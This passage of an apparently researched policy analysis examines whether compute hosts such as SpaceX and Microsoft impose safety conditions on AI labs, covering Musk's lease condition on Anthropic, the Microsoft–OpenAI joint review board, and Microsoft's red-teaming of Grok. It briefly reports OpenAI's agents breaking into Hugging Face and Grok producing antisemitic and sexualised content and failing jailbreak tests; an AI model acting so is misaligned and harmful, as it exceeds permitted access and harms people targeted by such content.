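We can still ask how Musk's condition would work if it were binding.

SpaceX would decide whether Anthropic had broken the rule, and Willison assumed that in practice this meant Musk. Musk's opinion of Anthropic changed from "evil" to "impressed" in three months, and nobody has pointed to a change at Anthropic that would explain it. After the meetings, he told his followers that "nobody set off my evil detector". *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that in July he conceded that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and that he "was clearly wrong" about it. By November he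 was mocking its fears about superintelligence, according to *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (IBTimes UK, 2026). A lab can do little to comply with a rule if the person judging it changes his view of the lab this much for reasons of his own.

The standard is also vague. Musk's condition for renting machines to a lab is that it takes the "right steps" in how it works, but his condition for taking them back depends on what its AI does. A careful lab could therefore lose its machines after a single accident, while a careless one could keep them through luck. It is unclear how much harm counts as harm to humanity, or whether it matters if a human criminal was giving the AI orders. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations. Musk leased Anthropic a data centre six months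 later, so he presumably did not consider this disqualifying, but no published rule explains why.

SpaceX would have trouble getting evidence because it supplies raw computing power. It would have to rely on news reports, complaints, or Anthropic's own publications. Outsiders know the details of the Claude Code attacks mainly because Anthropic published them. If a lab could lose its data centre over such disclosures, it would have a strong reason to publish less.

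Musk described no way for Anthropic to contest a decision or fix the problem first. He did promise "a reasonable off-ramp" for commercial withdrawals. Anthropic might doubt that promise, because on the night before the Colossus announcement, xAI told developers that it would retire several Grok models on 15 May. Willison quoted one developer who complained of getting less than two weeks' notice after paying to move to one of those models.

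The penalty doesn't fit the offence very well either. Claude also runs on Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's machines, so if SpaceX took back Colossus, the model that had done the harm would still be running elsewhere. Anthropic uses its Colossus capacity mainly to answer Claude subscribers' requests, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Losing it would hurt Anthropic's business by forcing it to ration its service, but Anthropic could keep the dangerous model running and cut back on something else.

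### Safety reasons and commercial reasons

Musk has been much more specific about the commercial reasons for taking the computers back. He wrote on 28 May that the short lease "was our request, not Anthropic's", because SpaceX might need the compute itself. In early June he said SpaceX might renew the lease at a lower, equal or higher price, "or it may end", as Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reported.

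Once the fixed periods end, SpaceX would send the same 90-day notice whether it was worried about Claude or wanted the chips for Grok. Outsiders would have to rely on Musk's account of the reason. He could present a commercial decision as a safety measure, which would embarrass a competitor, or keep quiet about a real safety concern to avoid a lawsuit.

This overlap also weakens Anthropic's reason to comply. In the earlier example, a one-in-twenty chance of eviction justified spending up to about $670 million on meeting a safety condition. That figure holds only if Anthropic would otherwise keep the machines. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management told Roytburg in May that he saw a 20 percent chance of the deal ending within two years. If SpaceX would take the machines back for commercial reasons in 20 percent of cases, complying can protect Anthropic only in the other 80 percent, and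 is worth about $535 million. If a commercial withdrawal were 80 percent likely, complying would be worth about $134 million. Musk's remarks about needing the compute back make such a withdrawal seem more likely, which gives Anthropic less reason to meet his safety condition.

### What withdrawal would cost SpaceX

SpaceX would also have to be willing to lose the rent. Three idle months would cost it $9.3 billion, or 64 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The table shows the rent SpaceX would lose in the first year after Anthropic stopped paying the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month.

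| What happens to the machines | Rent lost in the first year |
|---|---|
| Idle for three months, then let at a 10 percent discount | $12.1bn |
| Idle for three months, then let at the same price | $9.3bn |
| Let at once at a 10 percent discount | $3.7bn |
| Let at once at the same price | none |
| Let at once for 10 percent more | gain of $3.7bn |

Switching off the machines would save some electricity but little money. Antoine Chkaiban, an analyst at New Street Research, estimated in May that the original deal would bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year, including more than $2.5 billion in cash profit. His revenue estimate was far too low, since the disclosed price was $15 billion a year. But his figures imply running costs of at most $1.5 billion a year, which are low because SpaceX had already paid for the building and the chips.

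The rent gives SpaceX a reason to give 90 days' notice even in an emergency, because Anthropic keeps paying while SpaceX looks for another customer. If SpaceX cuts Anthropic off immediately and has no replacement ready, it loses that income. So unless the danger were obvious, SpaceX would be tempted to let Claude run on its machines for another three months.

Waiting customers would change this completely, and SpaceX says it has them. Its lawyers told the SEC in June that it could "easily" redeploy the capacity to others because frontier compute was scarce. In November Musk said Google wanted more of SpaceX's compute (Kowalski 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). SpaceX had a motive for both statements, because it wanted to persuade the SEC that it didn't depend on Anthropic and investors that demand was strong. Google can also leave its existing lease on 90 days' notice from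 2027, so it might not replace Anthropic for long.

Prices offer some independent support. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips, or roughly $8,400 per chip. Under the June terms, Anthropic paid $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, or about $3,800 per chip. The comparison is rough, because Colossus 1 contains many older chips and Google may be getting newer ones. Still, the prices suggest that SpaceX could rent the newer part of Anthropic's capacity to another customer without much of a discount. Finding another customer for all of Colossus 1 might take longer, since few companies need 220,000 chips at once.

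SpaceX could also use the machines itself, but that option is not very convincing for Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that SpaceX rented the site out after having trouble with mismatched chips and with communication delays between Colossus 1 and its other data centres. Those problems would make it hard to combine Colossus 1 with the newer sites for one big training run. Colossus 1 could still answer questions from Grok's users, but Chkaiban estimated that Grok was earning less than $1 billion a year, far too little to replace Anthropic's rent. SpaceX has a better use for Anthropic's share of Colossus 2, where it was training Grok 5.

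### What there was to inherit

Any safety norms for Anthropic to inherit from SpaceX would have come from xAI.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, in its version of August 2025, covers misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the risk of losing control of a model. It sets numerical limits for releasing one. For example, xAI would accept a model that lied in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A clear number is easier to check than a promise to be responsible, but this one leaves room for a great deal of lying.

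xAI's conduct drew more criticism than its policy. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on X. Days later, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly objected. xAI published one the following month. Then, around the turn of the year, users of X found that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and some children, to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, some 23,000 of them apparently of children. xAI first restricted the feature to paying users, and later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. Musk questioned Anthropic about the good of humanity some four months later.

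Anthropic published its own framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Its usage policy also bans sexually explicit content. Claude had no image generator when the Grok scandal broke, so Anthropic had not faced a fully comparable problem. But the Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, graded both companies across many safety practices in summer 2025 and gave Anthropic a C+ and xAI a D. On that evidence, Anthropic would have become less careful if it had copied its new host.

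SpaceX could at most have demanded something stricter than its own practice, and there is no sign that it did. Musk said he had asked what Anthropic was already doing and liked the answers. He named no change he wanted. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", which is close to the standard Musk was applying. Since Anthropic already claims to meet that standard, it had no new norm to adopt from SpaceX.

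SpaceX may instead have used the interviews to choose a lab it considered careful to use its machines. But the interviews probably had little effect on the decision. SpaceX had expensive chips sitting idle and an IPO the following month. Analysts told Roytburg that the deal had little to do with Anthropic and a lot to do with SpaceX's need for a well-known AI customer in its prospectus. When Google became a tenant in June, the terms SpaceX disclosed covered the price, the number of chips and a delivery deadline.

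Anthropic raised customers' usage limits for Claude Code and its Opus models, citing the SpaceX capacity as the reason. This commercial change is the only policy change at Anthropic that clearly followed from the deal. Neither company has publicly linked a change in Anthropic's testing, usage rules or incident reporting to the lease. Engineers at the two companies could still influence each other informally, but they have less opportunity to do so than in Anthropic's work with Amazon, because SpaceX supplies standard Nvidia chips that need much less joint engineering.

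Anthropic did take on some of its host's reputation. xAI had initially run gas turbines at Colossus without Clean Air Act permits or pollution controls by classifying them as temporary. Willison cited credible reports linking the turbines to more hospital admissions. Andy Masley, a writer who often defends data centres against environmental criticism, said he would not run his computing there. By renting the site, Anthropic accepted a lower environmental standard than some of its sympathisers wanted.

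### Useful check or arbitrary leverage

Musk presented the condition as a check on his customers and compared it to SpaceX's launch business, which puts competitors' satellites into orbit on what he called fair terms. The condition has some merit because an AI lab normally judges its own conduct, and a host that could withdraw computing power would give it at least one outside party to worry about, without a new law. But the comparison supports Musk's promise of equal treatment better than his threat to withdraw computing power. Competitors can rely on a launch company because they know the terms in advance, whereas AI labs can learn very little from the phrase "harm humanity" about what would lead to a withdrawal.

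Most of the commentators thought the condition gave SpaceX leverage over Anthropic. Willison called it "a new form of supply chain risk" for Anthropic. Roytburg wrote that, if enforceable, it would give Musk a "powerful leash" on one of the three leading labs while he was suing the leaders of another. Munster was less concerned about the wording than about Musk, who "can change his mind". Andrew Moore, a former head of Google's cloud AI business, expected Anthropic to have fallback plans for the next three, six and twelve months.

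Anthropic then more than doubled what it was renting from SpaceX. Either it thought Musk was unlikely to carry out the threat, or it needed the machines enough to accept the risk. It also got a longer fixed period, which protects it through the winter. SpaceX's leverage should be greatest in spring 2027, when it can first leave the deal and Anthropic's replacement capacity is only starting to arrive. The chip company AMD is due to supply the first gigawatt of a new deal in the first half of that year, and about 401 megawatts from the data-centre company TeraWulf will follow from late 2027. Cape Fear Advisors expect Anthropic to drop Colossus first as the new machines come online, since it can stop paying SpaceX on 90 days' notice.

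## Microsoft and OpenAI: a joint safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI are the closest known case of a host and a tenant sharing a safety procedure, and they came much closer than SpaceX and Anthropic did. In 2021, when Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, the two companies set up a joint process for reviewing new models before release. The body that ran it became known as the Deployment Safety Board. In the best-known failure of this process, Microsoft was accused of ignoring it.

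### How the review worked

Microsoft described the process in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, prepared for the UK government's 2023 AI Safety Summit. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review. When a new model reached one, staff wrote a detailed account of the risks they had found, how they had measured them, and what they had done about them. They drew on Microsoft's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, and OpenAI's experience of building and releasing models. They included red-teaming and evaluations by outsiders where they thought it appropriate. The board then reviewed the model and its capabilities.

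Microsoft then itself reviewed any product it built on the model. That made sense because a model can behave quite differently inside a search engine, where the host can add filters and limit conversation length.

The joint review came before a model's first release or "downstream deployment", so it covered Microsoft's products as well as OpenAI's. As Microsoft described it, the board did not decide whether OpenAI could train a model. By the time the board reviewed a model, OpenAI had already paid to train it and both companies had products waiting for it.

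Microsoft said the board had reviewed several frontier models but named only GPT-4. Its description also leaves out who sat on the board, how they reached a decision, and whether they could block a release. A Microsoft spokesman later said that reviewers had "approved" the company's first GPT-4 product, which suggests that they could have refused. Outsiders don't know how the board would have settled a disagreement between the two companies.

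The board's founding date is a little unclear. A Microsoft spokesman dated the joint process to 2021 but also said that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the GPT-4 product in early 2023. The companies probably began with a looser arrangement and created a formal board later.

### The Bing test in India

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times that Microsoft had broken the joint rule. According to his account, reprinted in the NZ Herald, Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, then unreleased. Kokotajlo said colleagues told him that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

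Frank Shaw, the Microsoft spokesman, denied this, saying the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft had already told Semafor in February 2023 that the tests used "earlier models". But it later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft may have run several tests there with different models, in which case its first statement could have been partly true.

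Madhyamam was summarising a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. They reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Keach Hagey also wrote that Microsoft had skipped the joint approval. She added that OpenAI's independent directors found out only when an employee mentioned it to one of them after a board meeting. Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but these later reports support its central claim, which is probably true.

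The missed review may have had practical consequences. Microsoft launched the new Bing to the public in February 2023, this time with the reviewers' approval. Within days the chatbot had threatened some users and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him, and Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. Semafor reported that early testers had already run into problems with the chatbot. If Microsoft had taken the Indian test to the reviewers first, they could have asked the company to collect such complaints and report back before the public launch, though they might still have approved it.

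Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing. On this evidence, OpenAI, which relied on Microsoft's infrastructure, was the more cautious company, at least about this product.

OpenAI was not always strict about the joint board's reviews, however. Hagey reports that in late 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for proof and found that the board had approved only one. Altman later told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that according to the legal department a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the board's review. OpenAI's top lawyer told Murati that he had not said this. If Hagey is right, people at both companies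 sometimes treated the review as something to avoid.

OpenAI also could not easily have punished Microsoft for the Indian test. It relied on Microsoft for computing power, and the two companies were probably negotiating the multibillion-dollar investment they announced in January 2023. In the earlier model's terms, Microsoft was the company that had to comply, and *p*, the chance that OpenAI would cut it off, was close to zero.

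### Why Microsoft had so much influence

Microsoft had a part in reviewing GPT-4 because, besides hosting OpenAI's computing, it was OpenAI's main investor, had a licence to its technology, and sold its models. A company that only rented machines to OpenAI would never have had that role.

Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and was its exclusive cloud provider by 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Fortune (2023), which saw documents about the 2023 investment, wrote that Altman would "effectively" hand over control of OpenAI until Microsoft had recovered its money and made a profit. In practice, Microsoft's influence fell short of control. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft, which had no seat on the board.

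Microsoft strongly influenced what happened next by offering jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him. Hundreds of them threatened to accept, and Altman was back within days. The directors had said that he was not candid with them, and they had struggled to get straight answers about the joint board's approvals, among other things. In the partnership's biggest crisis, Microsoft used its power to keep its supplier of models intact and helped restore an executive whom the directors no longer trusted.

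After the crisis, Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to OpenAI's board meetings. It gave this up in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. Meyer (2024) welcomed the decision in *It's for the best that Microsoft and Apple won't be observing OpenAI's board meetings*. Regulators have good reason to worry that an observer who can pass on safety concerns can also pass on a competitor's plans.

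Microsoft could see much more of OpenAI's work than an ordinary host can. Microsoft (2023) explained in its guide to the new Bing that it had worked with GPT-4 for months before the public release. Semafor's *Microsoft’s star AI chief peers into OpenAI’s code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* (2024) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI and a co-founder of OpenAI's rival DeepMind, had been studying the secret algorithms behind OpenAI's models. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property allowed him to do so.

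With this access, Microsoft could have checked a safety condition by examining the model itself. But it had the access for commercial reasons, and few labs would give as much to a host that had not invested billions of dollars in them.

The dependence was also mutual, because Microsoft needed OpenAI's models for Bing, its Copilot assistants and its cloud customers. Pfeffer and Salancik would expect that need to reduce Microsoft's power over OpenAI as its supplier, and a jointly run board is roughly what two companies might agree to when neither can easily dictate to the other.

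### What changed when OpenAI found other hosts

Microsoft has since lost most of its exclusive rights. In January 2025 it agreed to let OpenAI use other hosts, but kept a right of first refusal on new capacity. It gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. In April 2026 the companies ended Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, allowing sales through competitors such as Amazon, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported.

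| Microsoft's role | Early 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Host | exclusive | one of several, with about a third of OpenAI's known compute contracts by value |
| Cloud seller of OpenAI's models | exclusive | OpenAI can sell through any cloud, but normally ships first on Microsoft's |
| Licence to OpenAI's technology | exclusive | non-exclusive, until 2032 |
| Investor | entitled to a large share of future profits | shareholder, with about 27 percent in October 2025 |

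More hosts make it harder for any one of them to stop a release. Suppose each cloud company has a 30 percent chance of refusing to sell a risky model. If only one company can sell it, the model has a 30 percent chance of staying off the cloud market. If three companies can sell it and they decide independently, all three must refuse to keep it off, and the chance falls to 2.7 percent. Real companies would not decide independently, since a frightening test result would worry all of them. But the most permissive host would still largely determine whether customers got the model.

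The April 2026 agreement also leaves unclear what happens if Microsoft objects to a model. OpenAI announced that its products would ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, this exception applies only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling. If Microsoft could run a model but refused on safety grounds, OpenAI might have to wait before selling it elsewhere. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, paraphrases the exception as applying when Microsoft is "unable or unwilling", which would let OpenAI go straight to another cloud. Foley's reading makes more commercial sense. The full contract may settle the point, but only a summary is public.

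The October 2025 terms included one reference to safety: Microsoft's licence would cover models developed after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The companies did not explain what the guardrails were or who would judge them. The condition applies to how Microsoft, the host, uses OpenAI's models, whereas a safety condition in a hosting contract would apply to OpenAI, the tenant. The April announcement mentions only the licence's 2032 date and the end of exclusivity, so it is unclear whether the guardrails are still required.

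### Whether the board still exists

Microsoft's later reports give more attention to its own reviews. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) doesn't mention the joint board in its passage on working with OpenAI. The passage says that OpenAI's research and safety framework and Microsoft's own standard laid the foundation for safely deploying the companies' "respective" technologies. The *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says that Microsoft's own experts reviewed every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft staff submitted more than 1,300 generative AI projects of all kinds for expert guidance in 2024.

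That review gives Microsoft a say over what it sells, whether or not the joint board still operates. But Microsoft cannot use it to stop OpenAI from releasing a model through ChatGPT or another cloud.

OpenAI has meanwhile built up its own oversight. When it restructured in October 2025, it signed an agreement with California's attorney general under which its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) describes the committee's job as overseeing risk management at OpenAI. When he joined, Christiano said that neither OpenAI nor the industry was on track to reduce the danger to an acceptable level.

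The committee is not fully independent of the business. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site, nine of the foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. But the committee's power to stop a release is set out in a public document, and a state official can hold OpenAI to it. As far as outsiders can tell, the Deployment Safety Board had neither advantage. The attorney general got this commitment by having the power to oppose the restructuring, without owning any of the infrastructure OpenAI relies on.

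OpenAI's latest safety plan, *Managing frontier AI risk*, also relies on internal checks. Published in November 2026 after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, it requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. In *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), Microsoft also calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. This position is only partly new, since Microsoft already supported government licensing in 2023.

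This suggests that the joint board has become less important, but not that the companies have abolished it. It could still meet whenever Microsoft wants to use a new OpenAI model. The strongest reason to doubt that it still matters is that OpenAI now has several hosts and its own committee with veto power, so it has much less need for an approval process shared with Microsoft.

It is unclear whether Oracle, Amazon or CoreWeave agreed on a similar procedure when they began hosting OpenAI. Oracle and CoreWeave would have less reason to want one, because they mainly supply computing power and a bad answer from ChatGPT does not appear under their names. Amazon has more reason, because it can now sell OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers. But it could protect itself with a private review like Microsoft's, without asking for a say over what OpenAI releases elsewhere.

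### Who influenced whom

The timing is consistent with OpenAI inheriting safety norms from Microsoft. OpenAI began to depend on Microsoft in 2019, and the joint process followed two years later. Microsoft also had relevant norms to pass on. It had started reviewing sensitive uses of AI in 2017, set up an AI red team in 2018, and developed its Responsible AI Standard in 2019.

But OpenAI was already cautious about releases before Microsoft invested. In February 2019 it announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, citing the risk of misuse. It released the model in stages over the next nine months. Labs that used other hosts, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also began testing models for dangerous abilities before release. OpenAI would therefore probably have had some kind of review without Microsoft, although perhaps with less paperwork.

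The design of the joint process suggests that both companies shaped it. Microsoft's programme for sensitive uses assesses systems by what they will be used for and whether they could injure people, affect their legal status or restrict their rights. The joint board started from what a model could do, which is closer to how frontier labs think about risk. The written record of risks and safeguards looks more like Microsoft's contribution. Microsoft published a framework based on dangerous capabilities in February 2025, more than a year after OpenAI's, so some of the influence may have run from OpenAI to its cloud provider.

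The board is best described as joint rule-making, and safety norms spread mainly through shared work. Staff from both companies prepared the same reviews for models that both would sell. A contract may have required this, since Microsoft was apparently supposed to get clearance for the Indian test, but no such clause is public. Fear of liability probably helped too, because Microsoft was putting its own name on the chatbot. There is little sign that Microsoft chose OpenAI for its safety norms. It chose OpenAI in 2019, before the joint process existed, because it wanted a leading lab for its cloud.

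## Microsoft with G42 and xAI: conditions set before hosting

Microsoft shared its release reviews with OpenAI partly because it needed OpenAI's models. It needed two other AI companies, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Elon Musk's xAI, much less, and it set conditions for both before it supplied or sold certain products or services. G42 had to sign a binding agreement on security and responsible AI. xAI had to wait while Microsoft's red team tested its Grok 4 model by attacking it.

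### The agreement with G42

G42 runs data centres, builds Arabic language models and sells AI services to governments and companies. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in G42 and put its president, Brad Smith, on G42's board, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Azure.

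In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the US House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42 because of its Chinese ties. CRN's *Microsoft To Invest $1.5B In UAE AI Developer G42* also cites the New York Times, which described G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and other executives as "associated with" DarkMatter, an Emirati cyber-intelligence and hacking firm.

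The two companies answered these worries with what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between Microsoft and G42, though the American and Emirati governments helped to shape it. Microsoft (2024) said that both companies would comply with American and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity, and would strengthen security at the infrastructure they ran together. It also promised "world-class best practices" in developing and deploying AI. Since the companies already had to obey the law, promising to do so adds little. The best practices could add a lot, but outsiders cannot tell which ones the agreement requires, who inspects G42, or how often, because the companies have published only summaries of it.

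Microsoft executives told Reuters in May 2024 that the safeguards included checks on who was using the technology and a bar on Chinese firms using it to train models. If G42 broke its commitments, Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. Like Broadcom's higher interest rate for Anthropic, a financial penalty is a more believable threat than eviction. Microsoft also would not have to go to an Emirati court to sue a company chaired by a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family. But arbitration is normally confidential, so the public might not hear about any penalty.

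Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the administration had not properly briefed Congress, and doubted that the safeguards would protect American technology from Chinese espionage. In July 2024 he and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor on the China committee, asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42's links to China before the partnership went any further. They were worried about who might get hold of chips and models, and said little about how carefully G42 tested its own models.

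The best public evidence on what happened next comes from the licences American companies need to send the most advanced AI chips to the UAE. In December 2024 Axios reported that the US government had approved chips for a data centre there that Microsoft would operate. The licence required Microsoft to keep out certain people, including those from countries under American arms embargoes. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had brought in the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips under the Biden administration's licences, and that the Trump administration had since approved the equivalent of another 60,400. Two administrations would probably not have approved these exports if they had known of a serious breach. But the licences covered Microsoft's own operations, so they are better evidence of Microsoft's security than of G42's behaviour, and they were also part of American diplomacy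 with the UAE.

### Microsoft's rules or Washington's

Most of the conditions on G42 look like American export policy written into a private contract.

G42 made its largest known concession before the deal. In late 2023, in response to American concerns, it said it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms and selling its Chinese investments, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. The same article describes Smith's board seat as an assurance that G42 would stay within the limits Washington expected on China. G42 may have distanced itself from China partly to attract an investor like Microsoft, but it would have needed to do so to get advanced chips from any American supplier.

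Later events support this reading. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 itself to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met strict security and reporting requirements. Microsoft was not the supplier. If the security conditions had been Microsoft's own idea, they should have weakened once G42 could get chips without Microsoft.

Microsoft did choose some of these conditions. It promised customer checks that, in early 2024, the US government had proposed for cloud companies but not required. The references to responsible AI also resemble Microsoft's internal programme more than anything in export law. Still, Microsoft had a strong commercial reason to offer whatever would satisfy the US government, because it could not bring cloud computing and AI to the global south through the partnership without licences. Smith told Bloomberg,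 in remarks quoted by EnterpriseAM, that American technology companies had no real data centres in some markets, and that the partnership could bring these services to the global south perhaps a decade sooner.

In February 2025, ten months after the deal, G42 published a frontier safety framework setting out which dangerous abilities it would test its models for. This is the one visible change in its safety practice that might count as inherited from Microsoft. Microsoft engineers may well have helped with the work, but G42 would probably have published something without them. Both companies had promised such a framework at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the deadline was the next summit, in Paris. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also published theirs that February.

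### Grok 3 and the delay to Grok 4

Microsoft sells Grok through its model marketplace, now called Microsoft Foundry, and runs the model on its own machines. Its only leverage over xAI was to refuse to sell Grok or to attach conditions to the sale. xAI trained the models elsewhere, so Microsoft could not threaten to take away the computers xAI needed for research.

Microsoft attached few conditions to hosting Grok 3. Warren (2025), in *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*, reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had pushed to get the model ready for the first day of the company's developer conference in May 2025. Microsoft offered a content filter, which screens answers for hate, violence and sexual material, but let customers "dial the safety settings up or down" (*Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry*, 2025).

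In July, Grok praised Hitler on X just as Microsoft was preparing to sell Grok 4. Warren's sources said this alarmed people inside the company. Microsoft usually offers OpenAI's new models on the day they come out, but it red-teamed Grok 4 throughout July, and one source called some of the early reports "very ugly". Microsoft then planned a private preview for a few customers.

xAI blamed the Hitler episode on the instructions it had given its bot on X. One line, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, told the bot that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Microsoft's customers would not be using those instructions, so if they had been the whole problem, Microsoft's tests should have gone fairly well. The "very ugly" reports suggest that Grok 4 had weaknesses of its own, although the source did not say what they were.

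Microsoft made Grok 4 generally available on 29 September, 82 days after xAI released it. Microsoft said in *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* that the two companies had worked closely for a month on "responsible design" and had put the model through safety tests. The content filter was now on by default. The catalogue page, Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025), also carried a warning, unusual for a seller, that Microsoft had found the model "less aligned" than the others it evaluated and sold directly. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content and did worse on tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

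Microsoft was not equally careful with every Grok model. When it launched Grok 4, it was already selling two other Grok models. One was Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model that xAI had released only ten days earlier. The other was a coding model, and Microsoft's *Grok Code Fast 1* gives much the same warning about it. The long delay for Grok 4 may have had as much to do with the headlines in July as with a fixed rule about testing.

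The delay also cost xAI little. Hosts' services brought in at most a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. If Grok was earning $1 billion a year and Azure would have brought in a quarter of that, the 82-day delay cost xAI about $56 million. The true figure is probably lower. A loss of that size might persuade a lab to write a better safety document, but it is unlikely to persuade one to retrain its best model.

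### After the image scandal

Microsoft kept selling Grok after the image scandal of early 2026. On 19 February it added Grok 4.1 Fast to Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents, according to a Microsoft notice reposted in PUPUWEB's *xAI Grok 4.1 Fast now available in Copilot Studio for US customers*. Eight days later it moved Grok 4 from preview to full release on Foundry and began selling Grok 4.1 Fast there.

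The Grok models on Foundry can read images but only write text, so Microsoft had some reason to see the scandal as outside its responsibility. It still added a new safeguard to its version of Grok 4.1, a safety prompt that customers cannot turn off (Moneypenny, 2026, *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives*). This prompt is a set of written instructions that the model receives before the customer's own text. Microsoft did not say that the scandal was the reason, and its own tests had again raised concerns.

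The warnings continued with later versions, as Microsoft's *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning*, Microsoft's *grok-4-20-reasoning* (for Grok 4.2) and Microsoft's *grok-4.3* show.

| Version | Microsoft's finding | Safeguards on Foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (May 2025) | none in the launch post | optional filter |
| Grok 4 (September 2025) | "less aligned" than others it sells | filter on by default |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (February 2026) | "less aligned" | fixed safety prompt; customers should also use the filter |
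| Grok 4.2 | "less safe" | customers must use the filter and their own safety instructions |
| Grok 4.3 | "less safe", with far more successful jailbreaks | same as for Grok 4.2 |

For the last two, Microsoft added that the required safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks". Microsoft's *grok-4.6*, which covers a newer version, lists uses to avoid but gives no test results.

Microsoft tightened its conditions over about a year but never published a score that a model had to reach. It sold all of these versions of xAI's model, including ones it described as less safe than every comparable model it sold. In practice, xAI had to accept a delay, a public warning and some extra safeguards around the model.

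### Whether xAI's own model changed

There is little sign that Microsoft's review led xAI to change the Grok it offers on its own website, on X and to developers who buy from it directly. If the review had spread a safety norm, xAI should have changed those versions too.

All the safeguards Microsoft described sit outside the model. A filter checks inputs and outputs, and a safety prompt adds text at the start. These don't change what the model has learned, and they don't carry over when another company sells it. xAI's *Microsoft Foundry*, a guide for developers, describes Microsoft's filter as a layer on top of xAI's own safety training. It says that most prompts written for xAI's direct service will work on Foundry with minimal changes, which suggests that Microsoft isn't selling a substantially different model. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* also lists grok.com and X among the places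 where people use that model.

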